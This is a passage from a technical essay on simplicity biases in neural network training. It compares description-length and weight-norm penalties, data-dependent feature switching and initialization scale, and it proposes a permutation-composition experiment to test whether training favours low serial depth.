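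Gradient descent can't minimize |H| because |H| changes in jumps, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic search. It repeatedly compared two networks and replaced the worse one with a randomly altered copy of the better, for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours. In the version shown here, the search started with copies of the perfect network and could change only weights and offsets. The last column shows how far the bits per test string ended up above the theoretical minimum.

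| Language | Network bits: start / MDL / L2 | Squared norm: start / MDL / L2 | Excess test bits: MDL / L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 139 / 139 / 268 | 15 / 15 / 4.4 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 241 / 239 / 445 | 16 / 16 / 5.8 | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 / 113 / 408 | 15 / 10 / 5.3 | 0.1% / 1.2% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 / 490 / 1,426 | 35 / 32 / 29 | 0.0% / 11.2% |
| Nested sums | 967 / 635 / 1,553 | 55 / 34 / 18 | 0.1% / 5.1% |
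| English fragment | 870 / 552 / 1,704 | 61 / 51 / 20 | 0.8% / 39.3% |

In every row, the L2 penalty led to smaller weights and a longer description than MDL did. The clearest case is a^n b^n c^n, where this happened even though the two final networks matched in their fit to the training data, to within one bit in 1,484, and in their test performance.

In the harder languages, the damage probably comes more from overfitting than from the penalty. The networks trained with L2 fit the training strings better than the perfect network did, because a finite sample never has exactly the true frequencies. Without any penalty, the search ended 19.5% above the minimum on Dyck-2 and 21.3% above it on nested sums, worse than with L2. When the search could also change the architecture, the squared norm on Dyck-1 rose from 15 to 25 under the L2 penalty, in exchange for a better fit. So L2 mostly failed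 to keep the network at the perfect solution, and it clearly pulled the network away only on the easy languages.

MDL doesn't always keep the perfect solution either. On Dyck-2, when the search could change the architecture, it replaced the perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one. The smaller network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data, and its test loss was 2% above the minimum. The replacement was still correct under MDL because it reduced the total description length by 243 bits.

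Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent without MDL, starting from perfect networks for the three counting languages. With no penalty, the excess test bits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. With L2, they rose from 0.8% to 4.4% on Dyck-1, and by less on the other two. These runs show which way training starts to move, but not where it would end. They lasted 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, with one random seed, and the squared norm fell by only 1% to 4%. If each epoch was a single update, the optimizer can hardly have moved any weight by more than about 0.1.

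Even without a penalty, the description length of the a^n b^n network jumped from 274 bits to more than 5,500, because gradient descent slightly changed weights that were round numbers and made them long fractions. Gradient descent therefore doesn't favour short descriptions in this code. It could still favour them in a code that records each weight only as precisely as the function requires.

The stability test provides little evidence about speed. All these networks take one step per symbol, so the amount of computation can differ only if the architecture can change, and Abudy and colleagues compared bits, norms and errors, not operations. A network with a shorter description probably also had fewer connections, so MDL and a preference for less total computation would often have favored the same network. In a similar test in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, looped networks started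 from a fast solution and slowed down, but the slower solutions may have fit better.

### Why this doesn't contradict the theorem about norms

Musat proved that the smallest norm of a looped network tracks the length of the shortest program, yet the LSTM with the shortest description that counts exactly has a huge norm. The two results concern different kinds of network. Musat's weights have a fixed precision, so a network can't reduce its norm by replacing a round weight with a smaller one that takes longer to describe. Lan et al. and Abudy et al. allow such weights.

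Musat's networks also use ReLU units and an attention rule that selects only the highest score, so they can be exact without large weights. The LSTM needs large weights only because σ never reaches 1. For the same language, the free-form network of Abudy and colleagues has a squared norm of 15, about 1/27,000 that of the LSTM's memory cell.

The theorem also holds only in the limit of very long programs, whereas these networks can be described in a few hundred bits. It compares networks that compute exactly the same function, but an L2 penalty can favour a network that computes a slightly different one, as it did with the LSTMs. Finally, the theorem is about the best network overall, while a stability test follows a search from a single starting point.

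Whether small weights can be distinguished from a short description depends partly on the code used to describe the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) point out that an L2 penalty is equivalent to MDL when the weights are encoded with bell curves of fixed width. With a standard deviation of 1, a weight w takes about 0.72·w² bits plus a constant, so a weight of 127 takes about 11,600 bits, compared with 19 in the fraction code. The experiments therefore separate L2 from one particular description length, but they can't separate it from description length in general.

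### Which feature a network uses as data grow

If training acts like MDL, the amount of data should affect which solution it finds. Suppose one solution takes L1 bits to describe and c1 bits per training label, and a longer but more accurate one takes L2 and c2 (here L1 and L2 are lengths, not norms). The longer one gives the smaller total once the number of examples exceeds

N = (L2 − L1) / (c1 − c2)

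For example, if a rule is right 75% of the time, encoding the labels with it takes 0.81 bits per label. If that rule takes 100 bits to describe, and a nearly perfect rule takes 5,000 bits plus 0.05 bits per label, the nearly perfect rule gives the shorter total description after about 6,400 examples.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) tested this on images of coloured digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one setting, the colour gave the right answer 75% of the time and the shape always did. In another, the shape gave the right answer 85% of the time, but the colour always did when combined with a "watermark", a strip of 32 pixels that showed which of two colour codes applied. To use the watermark, the network had to memorize 100 different strips.

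With more data, the networks switched from colour to shape in the first setting and from shape to the watermark in the second. Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

The correlation doesn't separate description length from ease of discovery, because the estimate of length that Marty and colleagues used depends on how easily a network learns the feature. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the early predictions were than the final ones. A feature counts as simple by this measure if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that the number of examples a network needs to learn each feature separately predicts which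 one it will use when several are available.

A preference for small weights could also explain the switch. A network that fits 1,000 training images by colour has to memorize about 250 exceptions, and about 2,500 with 10,000 images. Memorizing them takes weights and units as well as bits, so preferences for small weights, low total work and short descriptions all predict that the network will eventually use the shape. They also predict that more watermarks will delay the switch to the watermark, which is what happened.

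A preference for low serial depth predicts neither, because a network can check any number of exceptions or watermarks in parallel. A penalty on the computation used for each image, like Graves's ponder cost, also predicts neither, at least in its simplest form. The total penalty grows with the number of images just as the prediction loss does, so more data wouldn't change which solution has the lower sum of the two.

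### The size of the starting weights

Weight norm also matters at the start of training. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) drew the starting weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ). For a layer with 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.05 when γ is 0.5 and about 0.015 when γ is 0.7.

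The transformers learned four operations on a number x: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each input contained x and a pair of operations to apply in order. The training data gave correct answers for 14 of the 16 possible pairs. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", it gave the wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10. The reverse order never appeared in training. Networks with small starting weights correctly answered x − 10 for the reverse order. Networks with larger starting weights answered x − 6, the same wrong answer they had been trained to give for the original order. With still larger starting weights, deep networks failed even on new examples of the pairs they had seen.

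In two-layer networks, the copying solution first merged the two operations, ignoring their order, and then looked up the result for x. The composing solution combined x with each operation separately and then merged the results. Both used two layers, so low serial depth doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that composing is simpler because the network learns four operations instead of ten unordered pairs.

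However, the answer x − 6 doesn't by itself show that a network memorized. Order makes no difference when one only adds and subtracts, so a network could learn the four operations, ignore order and store a single exception. To answer x − 10, it has to check the order before applying the exception, which might take a longer description. The case for simplicity therefore depends on what Zhang and colleagues found inside the networks. With small starting weights, many units in the first attention layer had nearly parallel weights, and the representations of numbers were arranged in numerical order.

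More weight decay, within limits, also helped networks compose. In further tests on translating commands, parsing sentences and checking chains of reasoning, small starting weights with strong weight decay beat large starting weights with weak decay. On the parsing task, the two versions fit the data almost equally well, with both getting more than 99% right on sentences like those in training, but they differed on new kinds of sentence. Zhang and colleagues changed both settings together in these tests, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

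The same solutions are available from either start, as with the ±1 starting weights for parity, so ease of discovery partly explains the effect, even if small starting weights lead to small, simple solutions. Grokking under weight decay can be explained in the same ways. But speed can't be the general cause, because Miller and colleagues also produced grokking in linear regression, where every solution takes the same amount of computation.

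## What experiment would isolate a speed bias?

On most tasks, the fast solution also has smaller weights, has a shorter description or is easier to find. The experiment proposed here uses a task where the slow solution has the shorter description and researchers can control which solution has the smaller weights. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

### The task: 32 shuffles of five items

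The network reads a sequence of 32 permutations of five items and has to output the final order. Each permutation either swaps the first two items or moves every item one place along, with the last going to the front. Together these two moves can produce all 120 orders. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, too many for a small network to memorize. The loss depends only on the final order, because computing every intermediate order in five steps would take 129 compositions, while computing only the final order takes 31.

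The loop applies one generator at a time, which takes 32 serial steps. It only has to store where each of the two generators sends the five items, which takes 30 bits at three bits per place. The tree combines neighbouring permutations in pairs and finishes in five steps. But from the second level on, it has to compose permutations that are no longer generators, so it needs a rule for composing any two. Storing that rule as a 120-by-120 table of 7-bit entries would take 100,800 bits.

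A network might find a much more compact rule by representing a permutation as a 5-by-5 grid of zeros and ones that shows which item is in which place. Composing two grids means checking whether both entries are 1 in each of 125 pairs, and a unit that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) can check one pair. Each unit has four parameters (weights and offsets) of size 1, so the rule has a squared norm of 500. Applying one of two known generators takes only 50 such units, with a squared norm of 200. The table leaves out the weights that fetch the inputs.

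| | Loop | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Serial steps | 32 | 5 |
| Compositions in all | 32 | 31 |
| Rules stored as tables | 30 bits | 100,800 bits |
| Rules stored as lists of connections | about 500 bits | about 1,700 bits |
| Units used in all | 1,600 | 3,875 |
| Squared norm, tied weights | 200 | 500 |
| Squared norm, untied weights | 6,400 | 2,500 |

The tree and the loop do nearly equal total work counted in compositions, but the tree does more than twice as much counted in units. The task therefore tests for a preference for low serial depth. A preference for low total work would slightly favour the loop.

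The tree's extra description length depends on how the network represents permutations. In Liu and colleagues' general construction for networks of logarithmic depth, layer width grows with the square of the number of states. Ignoring constants, the width is 25 if the states are the five places an item can occupy, and 14,400 if they are the 120 possible orders of all five items.

The network is a transformer with up to 40 passes, so both algorithms fit. In each pass, a position can combine its own state with the state of one other position. The network also receives each position's number and the number of the current pass, which a tied block needs to run the tree algorithm.

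### Six interventions

Tying or untying the weights reverses which solution has the smaller norm, as the table shows, but leaves both solutions' serial depths unchanged. Untying also adds parameters, which can change the result. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 12 layers' worth of computation on shuffles of four objects and tested them on sequences twice as long as in training. The tied network got 21% of positions right. An untied network got 26% with layers as wide as the tied network's, but 15% with layers narrowed to keep the number of parameters the same. The experiment should therefore include both kinds of untied network.

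Researchers can also switch off weight decay, but this may not remove every preference for small weights, since training usually starts from small ones. They can match the norms by doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights, which changes the norm but not the function. They can then hold the total norm constant by rescaling the whole network after each update.

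A stability test starts training from each solution in turn. Marchetti and colleagues show how to build both solutions from one module that composes two elements. Their formula guarantees that a width of 7,140 units is enough for all 120 permutations. A trained module could be much smaller, since *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* describes 100 networks trained on the same compositions with a single hidden layer of 128 units. A perfect network has almost no gradient, so researchers should add noise to the weights of both starting networks until each gets about half of its answers right. Training then has to repair the networks and could change their algorithms in the process.

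In another version, the network first learns one of the algorithms from intermediate labels, then trains on the final answer alone. The labels have to be the partial products that the algorithm computes. Sesodia and colleagues instead added a loss for predicting the ordinary output at layers 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer untied network. This helped two of five runs succeed at the higher learning rate, and the intermediate nodes became readable step by step instead of only in the last layers. But this loss would confound a test for speed bias because it rewards early answers.

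Sampling without gradients is possible only for a much smaller task, such as composing four permutations with a machine that performs three compositions in sequence. Each composition takes its first and second operands from the inputs and earlier results, so there are 16 × 25 × 36 = 14,400 ways to wire the machine. Six of these give the right product whatever the permutations are. Two of the six are the balanced tree, because either pair can be composed first, and only one is the left-to-right loop. Random wiring therefore produces the tree twice as often as the loop, even though this machine runs one composition at a time and gains nothing from the tree's lower depth. A high share of trees in a random sample would not by itself show a speed bias.

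The last intervention adds a halting unit without a ponder cost. Its initial values should make it equally likely to stop at any of the 40 passes, with a 1-in-40 chance of stopping at the first pass, 1 in 39 at the second if it gets there, and so on. Because the tree has the right answer from pass 5 onward, a unit with no preference among correct passes should spread its stops evenly over passes 5 to 40, with an average of 22.5, while a speed-biased unit should stop near pass 5. Researchers should add the unit only after the network has settled on an algorithm, because random stopping would otherwise favor the tree, which is right at 36 of the 40 passes, over the loop, which is right at nine.

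The next table lists what each explanation predicts on its own. Speed means low serial depth, and description length is measured in a language that allows repetition.

| Intervention | Speed bias | Short description | Small weights | Ease of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie or untie the weights | Tree in both | Loop in both | Loop if tied, tree if untied | Whichever training reaches first, which may differ |
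| Switch off weight decay and match the norms | Tree | Loop | No preference | Whichever training reaches first |
| Start at each solution | Loops turn into trees | Trees turn into loops | Both move to the smaller norm | Both stay |
| Supervise intermediate steps, then stop | Tree in the end | Loop in the end | Smaller norm in the end | The algorithm taught |
| Sample small networks without gradients | Trees more common than equally simple loops | Shorter solutions more common | Smaller weights more common, if the draws favour them | No prediction, because nothing is trained |
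| Allow halting at no charge | Stops once the answer is right | No preference among correct passes | No preference among correct passes | Depends on the unit's starting values |

### Why no single intervention is enough

Each row leaves at least two possible explanations. If an untied network learns the tree, the reason could be the tree's low depth or its small weights. If a tied network learns the loop, small weights and a short description both explain it, as expected from Musat's theorem, which relates the smallest norm of a looped network to program length. Untying the weights reverses the order of the norms, and it also reverses the order of the description lengths in a language that lists every layer separately. In that language, 32 copies of the loop's rule take about 16,000 bits, while five copies of the tree's rule take about 9,000.

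Even if the solutions have matching norms, description length or ease of discovery could still explain a preference between them. Starting training at each solution removes the need to find it, but if a loop then turns into a tree, the cause might be the tree's smaller norm or better fit. A halting unit may stop early because later passes damage the answer rather than because of a speed bias. If a bias appears in training but not in random samples, gradient descent must contribute to it, but this comparison doesn't show which property of the tree is responsible.

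Combining controls can rule out most of these alternatives. Researchers tie the weights and draw the inputs from all 120 permutations instead of two generators, so the loop needs the same general rule as the tree. Both make 31 compositions if the loop starts from the first permutation. In each pass, the block can read either the next permutation in line or the partner that the position would have in the tree. A single learned number determines which one it reads, with −1 for the loop and +1 for the tree. The two solutions then have the same norm, total work and description length, but the loop has a serial depth of 31 and the tree has a serial depth of 5.

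Half of the networks start with hand-built weights that implement a loop and half with hand-built weights that implement a tree, and the composition module is damaged equally in both. They train without weight decay and at a constant weight norm, and the halting unit is added afterwards. In case the hand-built networks are unusually fragile, the experiment also starts from networks that learned each algorithm from intermediate labels. Sampling random weights around both solutions shows whether working weights are equally common near each.

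If loops then turn into trees more often than trees turn into loops, small weights and short descriptions can't explain it. Ease of discovery is harder to rule out, because the gradient passes through 31 compositions in the loop and only five in the tree. If it shrinks by 10% at each composition, 4% of it remains in the loop and 59% in the tree. Rescaling the gradient after every composition would remove this difference in size, though the two solutions might still differ in how well they train.

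No experiment can isolate speed completely. Suppose the tree finishes its computation, then copies its state exactly for 26 passes before giving the answer. If the network always runs to the last pass, gradient descent computes the same updates with and without the copying, so training can't favour the quicker version. Under a loss that ignores time, the number of steps can affect training only through something that changes with it, such as accumulated errors, fading gradients or the behaviour of a halting unit. The experiment can remove these known channels and test whether a bias remains, but it can't rule out an unknown one.

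### Practical hazards

Researchers first have to establish which algorithm a trained network uses. Li and colleagues stress that the patterns they look for in probes and interventions are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm. Probes can also miss steps. In one looped network that Sesodia and colleagues examined, the right answer to an eight-hop question became readable by pass 10, but the nodes at hops 2 to 7 never did.

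Tests late in the computation are uninformative too. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping a single pass never spoiled a solved answer in any of the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, because the models had already finished by then. They recommend measuring when each part of the answer reaches its final value.

Even networks that only compose two permutations are hard to interpret. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports fully reverse-engineering such networks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead explains them through cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided, and warns that more than one theory can fit the same observations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) checks proposed explanations with a verifier program.

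The permutation task allows a more direct test, because the two algorithms compute different partial products. Only the tree computes the product of permutations 17 to 32, and only the loop computes the product of the first 20. Researchers can replace one of these products with another permutation partway through the network's computation. If the final answer changes exactly as it would in the corresponding algorithm, the network was using that product.

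Long loops may also be less numerically stable. If every step enlarges a small error by 10%, the error grows 21-fold in 32 steps but only 1.6-fold in five. The tree would then fit the data better, and training could produce it for that reason. Rounding each partial product to the nearest permutation would keep the errors from growing. Networks also differ in whether they repair errors on their own. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted results that four of their networks had already computed, one network restored almost all of them, while in the other three at least 95% of the damage remained.

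The network could also use a third algorithm that relies on a shortcut. A swap changes whether a permutation is odd or even and a rotation of five items doesn't, so the network can work out whether the answer is odd or even by counting swaps. To prevent this, researchers can replace the rotation of five with a rotation of the last four items, which is also odd. Counting swaps then doesn't help, because every product of 32 permutations is even.

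A loop might also read several inputs at once. With eight generators per step, it would need 256 small tables, or 3,840 bits, and would finish in four steps, beating the tree on both speed and table size. To rule this out, each position may read only one other position per pass. But a shortcut that exists in theory may still be hard to learn. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) compares two groups of 60 elements. One has a constant-depth solution in theory, but even on that group, transformers and two other kinds of model needed more depth for longer sequences.

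Training settings can favour one algorithm over another. A network can't learn the tree algorithm if it never learns to compose two arbitrary permutations. The smallest networks of Zhang and colleagues took about 4,000 steps to learn this for the 60 even permutations of five objects, but didn't learn it for all 120 permutations within 40,000 steps. When the researchers taught larger networks to compose pairs before giving them longer sequences, all ten runs succeeded. The learning rate also matters, and lowering it doesn't always help. At 0.0001, the looped and untied networks of Sesodia and colleagues each succeeded in only one run of five. Every version of the permutation experiment therefore needs the same initial training on pairs and a range of learning rates.

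The experiment needs many more runs than usual. If loops and trees were equally likely, five runs would all end the same way one time in 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 75–25 split at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 30 successful runs, and for a 60–40 split they need about 190. Only 8 of 22 runs by Zhang and colleagues learned to compose long sequences of even permutations from scratch. At that rate, 190 successes would take more than 500 runs. Sesodia and colleagues needed five and a half hours per network, and at that pace the runs would take nearly 3,000 hours on one graphics processor. Researchers also need to report failed runs, because if networks learning loops fail more often than those learning trees, the successful runs will look biased toward speed.

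### What would confirm or refute a speed bias

The clearest confirmation of a speed bias would be that damaged loops turn into trees more often than damaged trees turn into loops in the matched network, while both fit the training data equally well. The preference should survive changes of learning rate and optimizer, and appear in untied networks once their norms match. It should also grow with the difference in depth between loop and tree, which is 7 against 3 for eight permutations and 63 against 6 for 64. If the halting unit also stopped well before the average expected from an even spread, that would be separate evidence of a preference for less running time.

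A preference that reverses when the weights are untied would point to weight norm. If networks favour the loop when there are two generators but favour neither solution when there are 120, a bias toward short descriptions is the better explanation. Equal numbers of conversions in both directions would count against a speed bias large enough to detect with that number of runs. If almost every network keeps the algorithm it started with, we would learn little, because the damage may have been too slight for further training to produce a different algorithm.

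### What explicit charges can show

The nearest existing design puts a price on computation. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained 1,273 image classifiers with separate charges for channels, layers and recurrent steps. Each network had six layers of 48 channels and ran for five steps. The loss was

task error + λ_b · breadth + λ_d · depth + λ_t · time

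where each λ sets a price. The breadth and depth terms are weight penalties. The breadth term bears most heavily on the weakest channels, and the depth term on the last layers, so that a weight in layer 6 costs 1,296 times as much as the same weight in layer 1. The time term is the average step number, weighted by how much the final prediction relies on each step.

After training, Butkus and colleagues removed as many of the channels with the smallest weights as they could while keeping 98% of the accuracy above chance. With no penalty on depth or time, all 18 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs still used all six layers. At the highest depth penalty, only two layers stayed in use. The time penalty made less difference. Raising it from 0 to 1, with no penalty on channels or depth, lowered accuracy only from 88% to 85%.

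Penalties on resource use can show that solutions using fewer resources exist, that gradient descent can find them, and how much accuracy they lose. They can also show which resources can replace each other. Among networks with at least 85% accuracy, some used three layers and others six, and the average step ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. The networks trained without a depth penalty are only weak evidence against a strong default preference for few layers, because the extra layers may have improved the fit, and a layer counted as used if a single channel survived.

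But, as with a ponder cost, savings made under a penalty don't show whether a network would make them without one. This design also can't separate depth from weight norm, because the depth penalty is itself a penalty on weights and every run used ordinary weight decay. The time penalty doesn't shorten the computation, since all five steps always run. The penalties also began only after 15 to 20 passes through the training data, so the networks had already learned solutions without them and then had to shrink those solutions.

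A network could make a heavily penalized layer seem unused, while still using it, by making the layer's weights tiny and amplifying the signal later. Butkus and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the activations, which drowns out signals that become too faint. Any permutation experiment that measured depth by the size of the weights would need a similar safeguard.

A penalty on serial steps would still be useful in that experiment for measuring the strength of a bias. Researchers could vary the penalty per step from slightly negative, which rewards slowness, to slightly positive, and find the value at which loops and trees convert into each other equally often. Without a bias, that value should be zero. If it took a reward of 0.0001 per step to balance them, and the loop takes 26 more steps than the tree, then the network's preference for the tree without any penalty or reward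 would be equivalent to a difference of 0.0026 in the loss. That could decide between two solutions that fit almost equally well, but a slightly larger difference in fit would outweigh it.
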